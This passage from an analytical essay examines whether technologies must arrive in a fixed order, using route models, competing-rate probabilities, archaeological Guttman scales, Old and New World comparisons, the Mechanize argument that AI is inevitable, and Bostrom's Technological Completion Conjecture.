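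T(B) ≥ min over routes [max over the steps on a route of T(step)]

Both routes to the atomic bomb start with uranium ore, but only the plutonium route needs a nuclear reactor. The reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which is used in the bomb. Engineers on the other route separate the rarer, more fissile kind of uranium from the common kind. The first reactor started up in Chicago in December 1942, well before the first bomb, so the claim that reactors precede atomic bombs is true of our history. It is false of a history in which a government builds separation plants and never builds a reactor. The historical record alone would have misled us about whether a bomb requires a reactor, because it shows which steps people took but not which ones they could have skipped.

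Discovering a new route to a technology can remove prerequisites from the list but cannot add any. If someone found a third way to make an atomic bomb that used no uranium, uranium ore would no longer be a prerequisite. A reactor is already off the list, and no new route could put it back. A list of prerequisites based on the known routes is therefore provisional. To show that a step is a prerequisite, one has to give a reason why no route could avoid it, such as a conservation law.

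Alternative routes also reduce how much an ordering claim rules out. The first separation plant, the first reactor and the first bomb have six possible orders. If all six are equally likely, the claim that the plant and the reactor both precede the bomb leaves two orders and carries about 1.58 bits, while the claim that at least one of them precedes the bomb leaves four and carries about 0.58 bits. The information soon becomes negligible as the number of routes grows. Gilfillan counted 21 means of flying. If each depended on one separate invention, and all orders were again equally likely, the claim that at least one of those inventions comes before flight would carry log₂(22/21) bits, or about 0.07.

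Sandberg describes dependence and substitution in words, without a formal model. In his example of whale oil, petroleum products provided the same benefits and made whale oil unnecessary. A substitute can thus reduce demand for a capability that nobody has reached yet, and the steps towards it may never be taken even though nothing prevents them. The model of routes does not include this effect.

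### Competing rates

Graphs can show only whether an order is fixed or open. Many arguments about risk concern pairs of capabilities whose order is open but where one seems more likely to come first, and formalising these arguments requires probabilities.

A simple model gives each capability a constant yearly rate of arrival. Suppose A has a rate of 3 per cent a year, B has a rate of 1 per cent, and the two are independent. In any short period before either has arrived, A is three times as likely to arrive as B. If something arrives in that period, the chance that it is A is therefore 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. The same holds in every later period, so 0.75 is also the chance that A comes first overall:

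P(A first) = rate of A / (rate of A + rate of B)

The two rates add up to 4 per cent a year, so the expected wait for the first arrival is 1/0.04, or 25 years. Changing the rates gives the following results.

| Rate of A | Rate of B | Chance that A comes first | Expected wait for the first arrival (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 0.75 | 25 |
| 3% | 2% | 0.60 | 20 |
| 6% | 1% | 0.86 | 14.3 |
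| 6% | 2% | 0.75 | 12.5 |

Doubling the rate of B alone reduces A's chance of coming first to 0.6. Doubling both rates leaves the chance at 0.75 and halves the wait to 12.5 years. Any speed-up that multiplies both rates by the same factor also leaves the chance unchanged, even if the factor varies from year to year. General progress therefore doesn't favour either capability in this model, though whether it makes the world safer depends on more than order.

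In the model, both capabilities eventually arrive. Suppose instead that there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that all research stops for good. A now comes first with probability 0.6, B comes first with probability 0.2, and neither ever arrives with probability 0.2. A still comes first in three quarters of the histories in which either arrives. But "A strictly precedes B" now has probability 0.6, while "A weakly precedes B" has probability 0.8, because two infinite arrival times count as a tie. Reporting only one of these figures could badly mislead readers.

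A constant rate also implies that past work doesn't affect the chance of success, so a laboratory that has tried for a century is as likely to succeed next year as one that has just started. This is plausible when success depends on one lucky discovery, but not when a project has many stages. Sandberg notes that a technology's performance often follows an S-shaped curve and takes off only after heavy investment.

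Dividing a project into stages changes the odds even if the average wait stays the same. Suppose that A has a rate of 3 per cent a year and B has a rate of 1 per cent, so B takes 100 years on average and A has a 0.75 chance of coming first. Now suppose that B has two stages, one after the other, each with a rate of 2 per cent. B still takes 100 years on average, but it must now complete both stages before A arrives. It completes each one ahead of A with probability 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4, so it comes first with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, which raises A's chance from 0.75 to 0.84. A forecaster who knows only how long each capability takes on average therefore doesn't know the odds on their order.

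Independence is perhaps the weakest assumption. Two capabilities may rely on the same tools, so a breakthrough brings both closer, or one may help to produce the other. Sandberg lists several ways an early technology can influence later ones: it can attract the investment, set the standard that rivals have to meet, and shape the regulations they face. In all these cases the rate of B changes when A arrives. This affects how long B takes and the order of everything after it, but not which of the two comes first.

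### When "probably before" runs in a circle

Strict precedence is transitive. If the bomb arrives before the shield and the shield before the treaty, the bomb arrives before the treaty. But if the bomb will probably arrive before the shield, and the shield will probably arrive before the treaty, it does not follow that the bomb will probably arrive before the treaty.

Suppose that three capabilities will each arrive in one of three future decades. The decades are equally likely, and the three capabilities are independent:

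- A arrives in decade 2, 4 or 9.
- B arrives in decade 1, 6 or 8.
- C arrives in decade 3, 5 or 7.

Each pair has nine equally likely combinations of arrival decades. B precedes A in five of them: one where A arrives in decade 2, one where A arrives in decade 4, and all three where A arrives in decade 9. C precedes B in five, two where B arrives in decade 6 and three where B arrives in decade 8. A precedes C in five, one where C arrives in decade 3 and two for each of C's other two possible decades. So B probably precedes A, A probably precedes C, and C probably precedes B, each with probability 5/9.

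Each of the 27 possible histories puts the three capabilities in a definite sequence, so none of them contains a circle. The circle exists only among the pairwise probabilities, because a different set of histories makes up the majority for each pair. Comparing average arrival times would not expose the circle, since all three capabilities arrive in decade 5 on average.

A set of forecasts about pairs may therefore not combine into a forecast of the whole sequence. Three expert panels, each comparing a different pair of technologies, could all be right about which will probably come first, yet no ranking would fit all three reports. A ministry that needs to know which technology will come first of all has to ask that directly. In this example, A comes first in 10 of the 27 combinations, B in 10 and C in only 7, so C is the least likely to come first overall, even though it will probably come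 before B.

A circle can arise only when the probabilities are fairly close to one half. At most two of its three claims can be true in any one history, so their probabilities add up to at most 2, and at least one must be 2/3 or lower. The same reasoning gives a lower bound when two claims are linked. If A precedes B with probability 0.9 and B precedes C with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one of these fails is at most 0.2, so A precedes C with probability at least 0.8, whether or not the arrival times are independent. If the two probabilities are 5/9, the lower bound falls to 1/9, which is nearly useless.

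Constant independent rates never produce a circle, because the capability with the higher rate is always more likely to come first, and rates can be ranked from highest to lowest. The circle in the example arises from the shapes of the distributions. B has a one-in-three chance of arriving very early and otherwise arrives late, while C always arrives in the middle. Technologies could plausibly follow this pattern. One capability might come quickly if a known shortcut works and slowly if it doesn't, while a rival relies on steady engineering.

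### Drawing the map in advance

In all these models, someone has to supply the arrows, routes and rates. In strategy games, the designer supplies the arrows as a "tech tree", a chart of which inventions unlock which others. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that researchers draw a tech tree for the real world, covering technologies that don't exist yet.

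Ćirković is replying to Bostrom's urn of inventions, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He objects that this treats technological development as essentially random, and that Bostrom's remedies of surveillance and policing start only once the danger is near. He would rather find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. Researchers would first map the space of possible technologies and then assess the risks along each branch. Governments might later suppress the worst branches, but he thinks the map would be worth having even if they didn't. His criticism is a little unfair, since Bostrom does describe the urn as tubular, which means some balls can be reached only after others have been drawn.

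Ćirković thinks such a map is possible because people can explain each step in a new device's development in terms of technologies that already exist or lie close by. He argues that a device always takes a long process of developing, testing and improving, even if it looks like one engineer's flash of genius. He compares the map-maker to a good car mechanic, who doesn't know all of a car's tens of thousands of parts but knows which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. The map could be a similarly compact summary.

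The comparison helps him with the size of the problem but not with its novelty. A mechanic learns from cars that somebody has already designed, built and broken. Explaining a step after someone has taken it is also much easier than naming it beforehand. For example, Ćirković recalls that H. G. Wells described nuclear warfare in a 1914 novel, which helped to inspire Szilard. Wells had found a black ball almost twenty years before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. A map made in 1914 could have included nuclear weapons but not the route to them, because the chain reaction depends on the neutron, which physicists discovered only in 1932.

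For technologies that nobody yet knows how to build, Ćirković points to exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics permits and what human scientists could plausibly reach. This approach is good at establishing that a capability is possible. For the nearer term, he mentions industry methods that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations into a weighted score, with some allowance for vague or conflicting judgements. An aerospace company might well use them to compare options its engineers have already thought of, but they are less suited to finding new ones.

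Ćirković considers the objection that the space is too complex to map. Fifty capabilities form only 1,225 pairs, which a panel of experts could discuss one by one. But a route in the models above is a combination of capabilities, and fifty capabilities can form more than a quadrillion combinations. Sandberg makes a similar point about machines, whose possible designs multiply exponentially with the number of parts. Ćirković's imagined critic adds that the worst dangers may come from how a society uses a technology, as with a much more powerful successor to deepfakes, and that this would be even harder to predict.

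In reply, Ćirković lists experts who wrongly declared something impossible. Auguste Comte thought that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, Orville Wright that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann, in 1949, that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković concludes that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic, but rightly admits that none of this shows the problem can be solved. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose these verdicts for having failed, and at least as many people have correctly said that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine.

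An incomplete map would still be useful if its readers knew which way it was likely to be wrong. Omitting an obstacle makes a technology look closer than it is, while omitting a route makes it look further away and may make it appear to depend on steps that people can skip. The second mistake is more dangerous when the technology is a weapon. For example, a government that believed every atomic bomb needed a reactor would watch for reactors and miss a uranium enrichment plant.

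Ćirković allows that the map could include probabilities as well as fixed dependencies, and says it would be independent of technological determinism. Even a fully deterministic map would show where it was relatively safe to go without guaranteeing that anyone went there. A map with probabilities would need a spread of possible dates for each technology and some estimate of how the dates depend on one another, which is far more than a game's tech tree contains and much harder to obtain. Labelling the lines between pairs of technologies "probably before" would not be enough, because the labels can form a cycle in which A is probably before B, B is probably before C, and C is probably before A.

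## Evidence that technologies arrive in a fixed order

Most of the evidence for the arrows on a map like Ćirković's comes from the past. Heilbroner saw a fixed sequence there, "one and only one grand avenue of advance", on which no society can reach the hydroelectric plant before the steam-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. His claim covers only societies that want to originate and apply such technology, so a people that never industrialises doesn't refute it. He admitted that he knew of no empirical studies of the question.

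### Heilbroner's case

Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often hit on the same thing at about the same time. Most advances look like small steps. And he thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead. He acknowledged that this was nothing like a proof.

Even if simultaneous invention is common, it doesn't show that the ingredients of an invention had to arrive in the order they did. Simultaneous inventors can usually read the same journals and buy the same materials, so the coincidence suggests that inventions tend to follow soon after their ingredients become available. This is useful to know because a prerequisite graph gives an earliest date for the telegraph but no latest one.

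The absence of leaps is also weaker evidence for a fixed order than it seems. Heilbroner remarks that nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. If technology advances only by small steps, no society can skip far ahead of what it knows, but there may still be many possible sequences of small steps.

People who are willing to predict technological developments can still be wrong, and Heilbroner cites a catalogue of embarrassing mistakes. Accurate predictions would show that the next few decades depend heavily on what people already know. Forecasters in a world with a different past would start from different knowledge, and might predict a different sequence just as accurately.

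Heilbroner makes a better argument when he explains the evidence by two constraints. One is knowledge, since engineers can hardly apply what nobody knows. The other is material competence. A useful steam engine requires large iron cylinders of tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Other industries must also be able to adapt their products to a new machine. That requires specialised firms and therefore a large stock of capital, which a society accumulates slowly.

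These constraints explain why particular technologies could not have come earlier, but they don't justify every step in Heilbroner's sequence. A hydroelectric plant needs a water turbine, a generator and wire, and none of these runs on steam. It also needs accurately machined metal, but a waterwheel powered the boring machine with which John Wilkinson made Watt's cylinders in the 1770s. A country with fast rivers and no coal might have gone from watermills to hydroelectricity without an age of steam, though perhaps much more slowly. Heilbroner himself warned that people reasoning about technical sequences easily mistake "after" for "because of".

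He also suggested in a footnote that science itself may grow in stages, because it developed along roughly parallel lines in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and the West since the Renaissance. But Arab scholars translated Greek works and Europeans translated Arabic ones, so these are closer to two independent cases than four.

### Inventions with more than one inventor

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University made the best-known early count of multiple inventions in their paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* reports that they found 148 innovations made independently by more than one person, usually within the same decade. The blog (Roughly) Daily dates the paper to 1922 and reports that the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples by 1961. Merton also noted that people had repeatedly rediscovered the idea of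 multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

A list of cases doesn't give a rate, as (Roughly) Daily points out. It would mean one thing if Ogburn and Thomas had found their 148 among 200 important inventions and quite another if they had found them among 20,000. Even a high rate would leave the order open. Imagine 1,000 inventions within reach, all equally easy, and 1,000 inventors who each choose one at random and succeed. On average:

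- about 368 of the inventions have no inventor
- about 368 have exactly one
- about 264 have two or more

Of the 632 inventions that somebody makes, 264, or 42 per cent, are multiples, even though chance alone decides which inventions come now and which have to wait. Frequent multiples are good evidence that few inventions depend on one irreplaceable person. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both filed for patents on integrated circuits in 1959, so the world would probably have had them by about then without either man. That doesn't tell us whether integrated circuits could have come before, say, the jet engine.

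### Scales of cultural traits

Anthropologists have used Guttman scaling, which Louis Guttman devised for questionnaires, to look for a fixed order. The researcher records which traits each society has and tries to arrange the traits so that any society with a later trait also has all the earlier ones. Here is a perfect scale for four imaginary societies.

| Society | Farming | Metalworking | Writing |
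|---|---|---|---|
| P | no | no | no |
| Q | yes | no | no |
| R | yes | yes | no |
| S | yes | yes | yes |

Three traits can combine in eight ways, and only these four fit the scale. A society with writing but no metal would count as an error. With 15 traits, only 16 of the 32,768 possible combinations fit, so a close match on a long scale is unlikely to be an accident.

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro read such scales as history, with the most widespread traits appearing first and the rarest last. In a 1970 study, he ranked 100 societies by how many of several hundred traits each one had. Murdock and Provost (1973), in *Measurement of Cultural Complexity*, called the study a noteworthy exception in a field that had rarely tested its sequences with numbers. They set out to check his results on 186 societies by grading ten groups of traits on five-point scales.

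This reading can get the order wrong, because a later trait can become more common by spreading quickly. Suppose that in some country every village with landline telephones also has mobile phones, while many other villages have only mobiles. The villages form a perfect scale with mobiles at the bottom, so on Carneiro's reading mobiles came first. But in the villages that have both, landlines probably came decades earlier.

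Graves, Kobrin and Graves (1969) made the same objection in *Historical Inferences from Guttman Scales*. They compared the method to the discredited "age-area" hypothesis, which inferred a trait's age from how widely it had spread. They also gathered data on 24 traits in 40 Mexican communities, along with the actual historical sequences, and disputed Carneiro's kind of inference on theoretical and empirical grounds.

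Archaeology can help because it covers many dates. In *Universal Patterns in Cultural Evolution*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) began with an 11-trait scale Linton Freeman built in 1957 from 52 living cultures. They dropped money, which none of their cases had, and two traits that are hard to detect in archaeological remains. They then coded the remaining eight traits for 20 prehistoric traditions drawn at random from a worldwide catalogue. Because short scales can fit well by chance, they also built a 15-trait scale from 289 traditions.

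| Measure | 20 traditions, 8 traits | 289 traditions, 15 traits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entries the scale reproduces | 0.988 | 0.968 |
| Share expected from each trait's frequency alone | 0.781 | 0.709 |
| Share of the remaining errors that the scale removes | 0.943 | 0.892 |

The small sample has 20 × 8 = 160 yes-or-no entries. Always guessing the more common answer for each trait would produce about 35 errors, while the scale produces two. In the large sample, the same guessing would produce about 1,260 errors, while the scale produces about 140. The fit is excellent by the usual standards for this method.

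The order on the longer scale is ceramics, domesticated plants or animals, settled life, inequality, more than one person per square mile, reliance on food production, villages of over 100 people, metal production, social classes, towns of over 400, states, more than 25 people per square mile, wheeled transport, writing, and money.

Part of this order is logically guaranteed. A region with more than 25 people per square mile also has more than one person per square mile, a society with a town of 400 has a settlement of over 100, and reliance on food production requires domesticated plants or animals. Because each later trait includes the earlier one, these pairs improve the fit without providing any evidence about history. Most of the other traits describe how people lived together, so only a few entries bear on the order of technologies.

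A deeper problem is that the 289 traditions did not develop independently. People copy their neighbours and inherit from their ancestors, so a sequence that happened once and then spread can appear in the data many times. On Peregrine and colleagues' scale, ceramics come before domesticates, and they report that only eight of the 289 traditions break that rule. All eight are in places where people are thought to have domesticated plants or animals for themselves. Such places are the best test of the rule, because people who got their crops from neighbours could have got pots from them too.

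The paper's most direct evidence comes from tracking eight regions through time: the valleys of the Yellow River, the Nile and the Indus, Mesopotamia, West Africa, highland and lowland Peru, and highland Mesoamerica. The traits appear mostly in the order of the scale, although five of the eight regions break the rule about ceramics. Several traits also tend to appear together, such as metals, social classes, towns and states. Peregrine and colleagues interpret these clusters as sudden leaps, which fits poorly with Heilbroner's smooth advance. But the clusters may appear only because archaeological periods are too long to show which trait came first.

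### Circuits that evolve on a computer

Researchers can't rerun history, but they can run a simple simulation of it many times. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) built one from logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1. A run normally starts with one simple circuit, the NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step, the program wires together up to 12 existing components at random and compares the result with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. It keeps the new circuit as a component for later circuits if it comes closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or does the same job with less circuitry.

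Within 250,000 steps the program had produced circuits as complicated as a 4-bit adder, which adds two four-digit binary numbers, but the order in which circuits appeared differed between runs. In some runs it found implication, which gives 0 only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, before it found negation, a simpler function that swaps 0 and 1. In one such run, later circuits used implication heavily until more efficient components gradually replaced it.

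How quickly the program built adders depended heavily on its list of needs. When Arthur and Polak cut the list down to needs that help with addition, the program built an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With more general needs, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to build even a 4-bit adder. Arthur and Polak then removed from the short list an intermediate need, the full adder, which adds two digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. After a million steps, the program hadn't built even a 2-bit adder.

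The program could find a 2-bit adder without first finding a full adder, and occasionally did so when the full adder was on its list of needs. Components that it had kept as partial successes at the full adder also turned out to be useful for the 2-bit adder. With the full adder off the list, the program was less likely to keep those components, so random search became very unlikely to find the 2-bit adder, though it was still possible.

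The order in which technologies arrive can also depend on people's needs, which prerequisite graphs leave out. Arthur and Polak mention that radar relied on ways of amplifying signals and generating waves, and also on the earlier needs that had led people to develop them. A civilisation with no use for radio might go without radar for a very long time, even if it had the materials. The order would then depend partly on what people wanted, which varies more between societies than physical constraints do.

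We can't infer from the simulation how strict the order is in real life. The program builds circuits only from components it already has, so Arthur and Polak assumed from the start that complex circuits depend on simpler ones. They also chose needs that build on one another in regular patterns. When they replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, the program did worse. Real inventors don't wire parts together at random as the program does, and an engineer who understood addition could design a 2-bit adder without relying on chance.

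### The Old World and the New

Ideally, we would test for a fixed order by comparing several inhabited planets. The closest available test is to compare the Americas with the Old World, because their peoples had almost no contact for more than 10,000 years before 1492. The table shows the order in which four capabilities first appeared in four regions, using dates that archaeologists now widely accept.

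| Region | Order of first appearance |
|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | farming, pottery, smelted metal, writing |
| China | pottery, farming, smelted metal, writing |
| Mesoamerica | farming, pottery, writing, smelted metal |
| Central Andes | farming, pottery, smelted metal |

The Andes have no entry for writing because the Inca kept their records on knotted cords, which most scholars don't count as writing.

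Pottery came before farming in some regions and after it in others. Sherds from Xianrendong Cave in southern China are about 20,000 years old, but farming in China began only about 10,000 years ago. Hunter-gatherers in Japan were making pots more than 15,000 years ago. These finds contradict archaeologists' earlier view that settled farmers invented pottery. In Southwest Asia, people grew domesticated cereals for more than a thousand years before pottery became common, and archaeologists call that period the Pre-Pottery Neolithic. In Peru, the people of Caral were farming and building large stone platforms around 2600 BCE, centuries before the area had pottery.

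So neither pottery nor farming is a prerequisite for the other. A pot is one way to store and cook food, but baskets, gourds, skins and stone bowls can serve many of the same purposes.

Metalworking and writing also appeared in different orders in different places. People in Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, were carving written signs by about 500 BCE. Teotihuacan, near today's Mexico City, grew to perhaps 100,000 inhabitants in the first centuries CE. Metalworking reached western Mexico only around 600 CE or later, probably by sea from South America. On the scale of 15 traits, metal production comes before towns, states and writing, but Mesoamerica had all three before metalworking arrived.

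Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay animals but had no carts, and no horses or oxen to pull them. The wheel is perhaps the clearest case of the order of development depending on local conditions, since a cart is much less attractive to people who have to haul it themselves.

The order also depends on how metalworking is defined. Around the Great Lakes of North America, hunter-gatherers were hammering tools out of natural lumps of copper at least 7,000 years ago, before they had farms or pottery. This is an exception to the order in the table if metalworking includes hammering, but not if it means only smelting, which extracts metal from ore.

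In most of Africa south of the Sahara, people went from stone tools to iron without the bronze age that separates them in the familiar sequence of stone, bronze, iron. Archaeologists have secure evidence of iron smelting there from the first millennium BCE. Some argue for much earlier dates, but others distrust the samples behind them. They also disagree about whether people there invented iron smelting or learned it from people further north.

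The strength of the African evidence depends on how that disagreement is resolved. If African smelters worked out iron smelting for themselves without experience of bronze, bronze is not a prerequisite for iron. If they learned it from others, the case shows only that a society can adopt iron without having had bronze, and the original inventors may still have needed long practice with copper. Heilbroner's claim is about societies that originate technology, so borrowing wouldn't refute a similar claim about metals. But most societies have borrowed most of the technology they use, which leaves very few histories for testing a claim about originators.

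### The dispute over Mechanize

In October 2025, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) revived the idea of a fixed order to argue that AI able to replace human workers entirely is inevitable. The essay is the manifesto of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate whole jobs, and it ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. It claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever we choose now. It concludes that people can only decide whether to hasten this AI or leave it to others.

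Some of the argument rests on multiple invention, where different people invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained the model in 2022. These examples suggest that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites. Like Ogburn and Thomas's list, they don't show that the prerequisites could have come in only one order.

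The comparison of isolated civilisations is more relevant. Barnett and colleagues write that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a people whose history had been separate from his own for over 10,000 years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigation, street grids, dyed cotton, currency, the concept of zero, monumental stone buildings and tax-collecting bureaucracies under a monarch. Barnett and colleagues take this as a sign that problems often have only one efficient solution.

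*Human agency at stake*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a reply from its author's colleague, who argued that technological histories diverge and that a few events have an outsized influence on them. The colleague also objected that the list of similarities was selective, because Spain ran an empire across the oceans while the Aztecs stayed on their own continent, and the two differed greatly in their capacity for organised violence. One could add that the Spanish had iron, guns, ploughs and carts, and the Aztecs did not.

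The objection is fair, and even a complete list would show only what two societies had in 1519, not the order in which either acquired it. Carneiro's scales had the same fault. Mesoamerica had cities and writing long before metal, while Southwest Asia had metal first. Spain also didn't develop everything on the list independently. The Spanish got zero from India by way of the Arab world, for instance, so the comparison is between the Americas and the whole of Eurasia.

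Barnett and colleagues wrote "roughly the same order", which allows for exceptions. But people in the Old World had wheeled vehicles by about 3500 BCE, and the Americas still had none 5,000 years later. If "roughly" covers a difference that large, the claim rules out very little. A government couldn't use it to predict which of two AI systems will come first when the likely gap between them is a few years.

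Other critics disputed the inference from the past to the future. The Cosmos Institute replied that people have steered technology before and may be able to do so again. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objected that the argument ignores how large-scale agency could change. Humanity isn't well coordinated now, but a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose its path through the tree of technologies. This is compatible with some technologies being prerequisites for others. Where a graph leaves two technologies unranked, a deliberate choice could settle what chance and the market have settled so far. A past in which hardly anyone tried to choose is weak evidence about what would happen if many people did. Whether all the paths would lead to the same place is a separate question.

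### What the four regions have in common

The four regions don't share one sequence, but they do share a broader pattern. Wherever smelted metal or writing appeared, both farming and pottery were already there. Of the 24 possible orders of four capabilities, this pattern allows four:

- farming, pottery, metal, writing
- farming, pottery, writing, metal
- pottery, farming, metal, writing
- pottery, farming, writing, metal

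The first three orders are those of Southwest Asia, Mesoamerica and China. If all possible orders are weighted equally, the pattern carries log₂(6), or about 2.58 bits, compared with log₂(24), or about 4.58 bits, for one fixed sequence. Four other capabilities might give a tidier or messier result.

The pattern also doesn't prove that farming and pottery are prerequisites. Farming probably matters to writing because it supports large populations with taxes and debts to record, but an unusually rich fishing society might have developed writing without it. Fire is more clearly a prerequisite for extracting copper from ore. People who have no metal can't build the equipment to extract it with electricity, so they have to heat the ore in a hot fire. A requirement like this comes from chemistry, so it applies in the Americas as much as in Asia.

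Arguments about risk seldom concern technologies where one requires the other, as smelting requires fire. A virus and the vaccine against it rely on much the same laboratories and knowledge, so either could be developed first. In this respect they resemble metalworking and writing, since metalworking came before writing in Southwest Asia but after it in Mexico.

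## The conjecture that every important capability will be reached

Societies that develop technologies in different orders can end up with the same capabilities. Mesoamerica and Southwest Asia, for example, both developed writing and metal smelting. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom extends this idea to the whole future. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that if efforts to develop science and technology "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

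The conjecture implies that T(A) is finite for every capability A that fits the description, but it implies nothing about when or in what order those capabilities will be reached. Bostrom compares the set of all basic capabilities that possible technologies could provide to a large box of finite volume, and research to pouring sand into it. The way people pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if they keep pouring, it eventually fills the whole box. A weapon and the shield against it would both be in the box, and the sand could reach either one first.

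### What the wording covers

Bostrom doesn't define "basic", but he separates capabilities from the technologies that provide them. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, imagined flying with an airscrew. The conjecture implies that people would eventually fly, not that they would use his machine.

The word "important" excludes trivial capabilities. Sandberg points out that people can't build all the things they could build individually, because the expansion of the universe limits the resources within reach and protons will probably decay, but he calls this objection uninteresting. In his view, the question is whether an advanced civilisation reaches all the significant capabilities, or could reach a missing one if somebody needed or wanted it. Allowing for missing capabilities weakens the claim considerably, since a civilisation that could develop a certain weapon within a decade, but never does,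 satisfies Sandberg's version and not Bostrom's.

The EA Forum's short reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* drops the words "important" and "basic" and covers all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. A single pointless capability that nobody ever acquires would refute that version.

A technology is "possible" if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, but people may disagree about which technologies qualify. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), sceptics such as the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn would hold that intelligence can come only from biological evolution. If they are right, the conjecture doesn't imply that anyone will build an intelligent machine. It might still imply that people will reach superintelligence, since Bostrom has argued elsewhere that they could do so by modifying biological brains.

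The conjecture applies only if research does not "effectively cease". If protons decay, research must stop some day, so on a literal reading this condition is never met and the conjecture is true but empty. Bostrom suggests another reading when he describes research as ceasing "before the enterprise is complete". But if only an end before completion counts as ceasing, then research that must end but doesn't "cease" will end after completion. The conjecture would then follow from its wording and the decay of protons, however technology developed. A better condition would specify an amount of research, such as today's level for the next 100,000 years.

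### How it could fail, and why Bostrom thinks it won't

Bostrom argues that the conjecture is not a tautology, because it could be false in two ways. A possible technology might always remain too difficult to develop, or people might become able to develop it but never do so, even though research on other things continues.

A capability can be physically possible but extremely difficult to reach. Suppose that it depends on one particular protein, a chain of 200 amino acids, and that no similar protein works even slightly. Living things use 20 main kinds of amino acid, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible chains. The protein breaks no law of physics, and a laboratory could make it if given the sequence. But without a theory to narrow the search, people could look until the last star burned out and not find it. Real inventors usually have partial successes to guide them, as Arthur and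 Polak's program did until they removed the full adder from its list of needs.

Bostrom's argument for the conjecture is mainly about neglected capabilities. He thinks people will eventually reach such a capability by an indirect route, or that better instruments and understanding will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Research funding decisions would then affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does.

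The history of penicillin fits this argument because the drug arrived after very long neglect. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, recounts that people had noticed for thousands of years that moulds and plants can stop bacteria from growing. Alexander Fleming noticed it again in 1928. Nobody seriously tried to develop a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace's own point is that economic incentives are weaker than people think.

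Whether neglect can last for ever depends on how the yearly chance of success changes. If a missing capability has a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it is still missing after 1,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the chance instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, perhaps because a ban becomes steadily more effective, the chances for all future years add up to only 2 per cent. The capability will then probably never arrive, even if research continues. Bostrom similarly says that a cycle of civilisational collapse and recovery will eventually break unless the chance of a break shrinks to zero fast enough. His argument for completion works only if the chance of developing a neglected technology does not shrink in this way, and he expects general progress to raise it.

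### Making the conjecture unfalsifiable

Suppose that research continues and people still can't control the weather in the year 3000. A defender of the conjecture could reply that weather control was never possible, that it isn't important, or that serious efforts had effectively stopped. Any of these replies might be correct. But if the defender's only evidence is that the capability is missing, the same replies are available for every missing capability, and the conjecture's terms are so elastic that nothing could refute it.

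People already make such replies about technologies that somebody chose not to develop. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes how, after a state gives up a strategic technology because of its risks, its cost or moral objections, observers conclude that the technology was never viable and that the state would have raced for it if it had been.

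The standard for importance is just as easy to adjust afterwards. Barnett and colleagues argue that the true test of restraint is a technology with unique capabilities, such as nuclear weapons. They discount nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do nearly the same job, and human cloning because its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear. Both points are reasonable, but they conclude that efforts to stop a technology fail when its advantages are quick and overwhelming, without saying how quick or how large. Anyone could therefore dismiss a technology that people did stop by saying its advantages were too slow or too small.

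The level of effort can also be defined as whatever is enough to succeed. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, assumes that people will realise any technology that physics doesn't prohibit, "provided that sufficient resources are invested". If "sufficient" is defined this way, the assumption is trivial. He adds the substantive assumption that somebody will realise every such technology whose expected benefits make the investment economically rational.

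The solution is to fix the terms beforehand. Someone could publish a list of capabilities today, each with an argument that physics permits it and an estimate that it would save at least a million lives a year. Some of the arguments could come from Eric Drexler's "theoretical applied science", a method Bostrom recommends and much like the exploratory engineering in Ćirković's proposal. The claim might be that if the world never spends less on research than it does now, people will have every capability on the list by the year 3000. One missing item would refute the claim, unless the physics turned out to be wrong. This version is much narrower than Bostrom's, because it has a deadline and leaves out everything nobody has thought of yet.

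### What finite evidence can show

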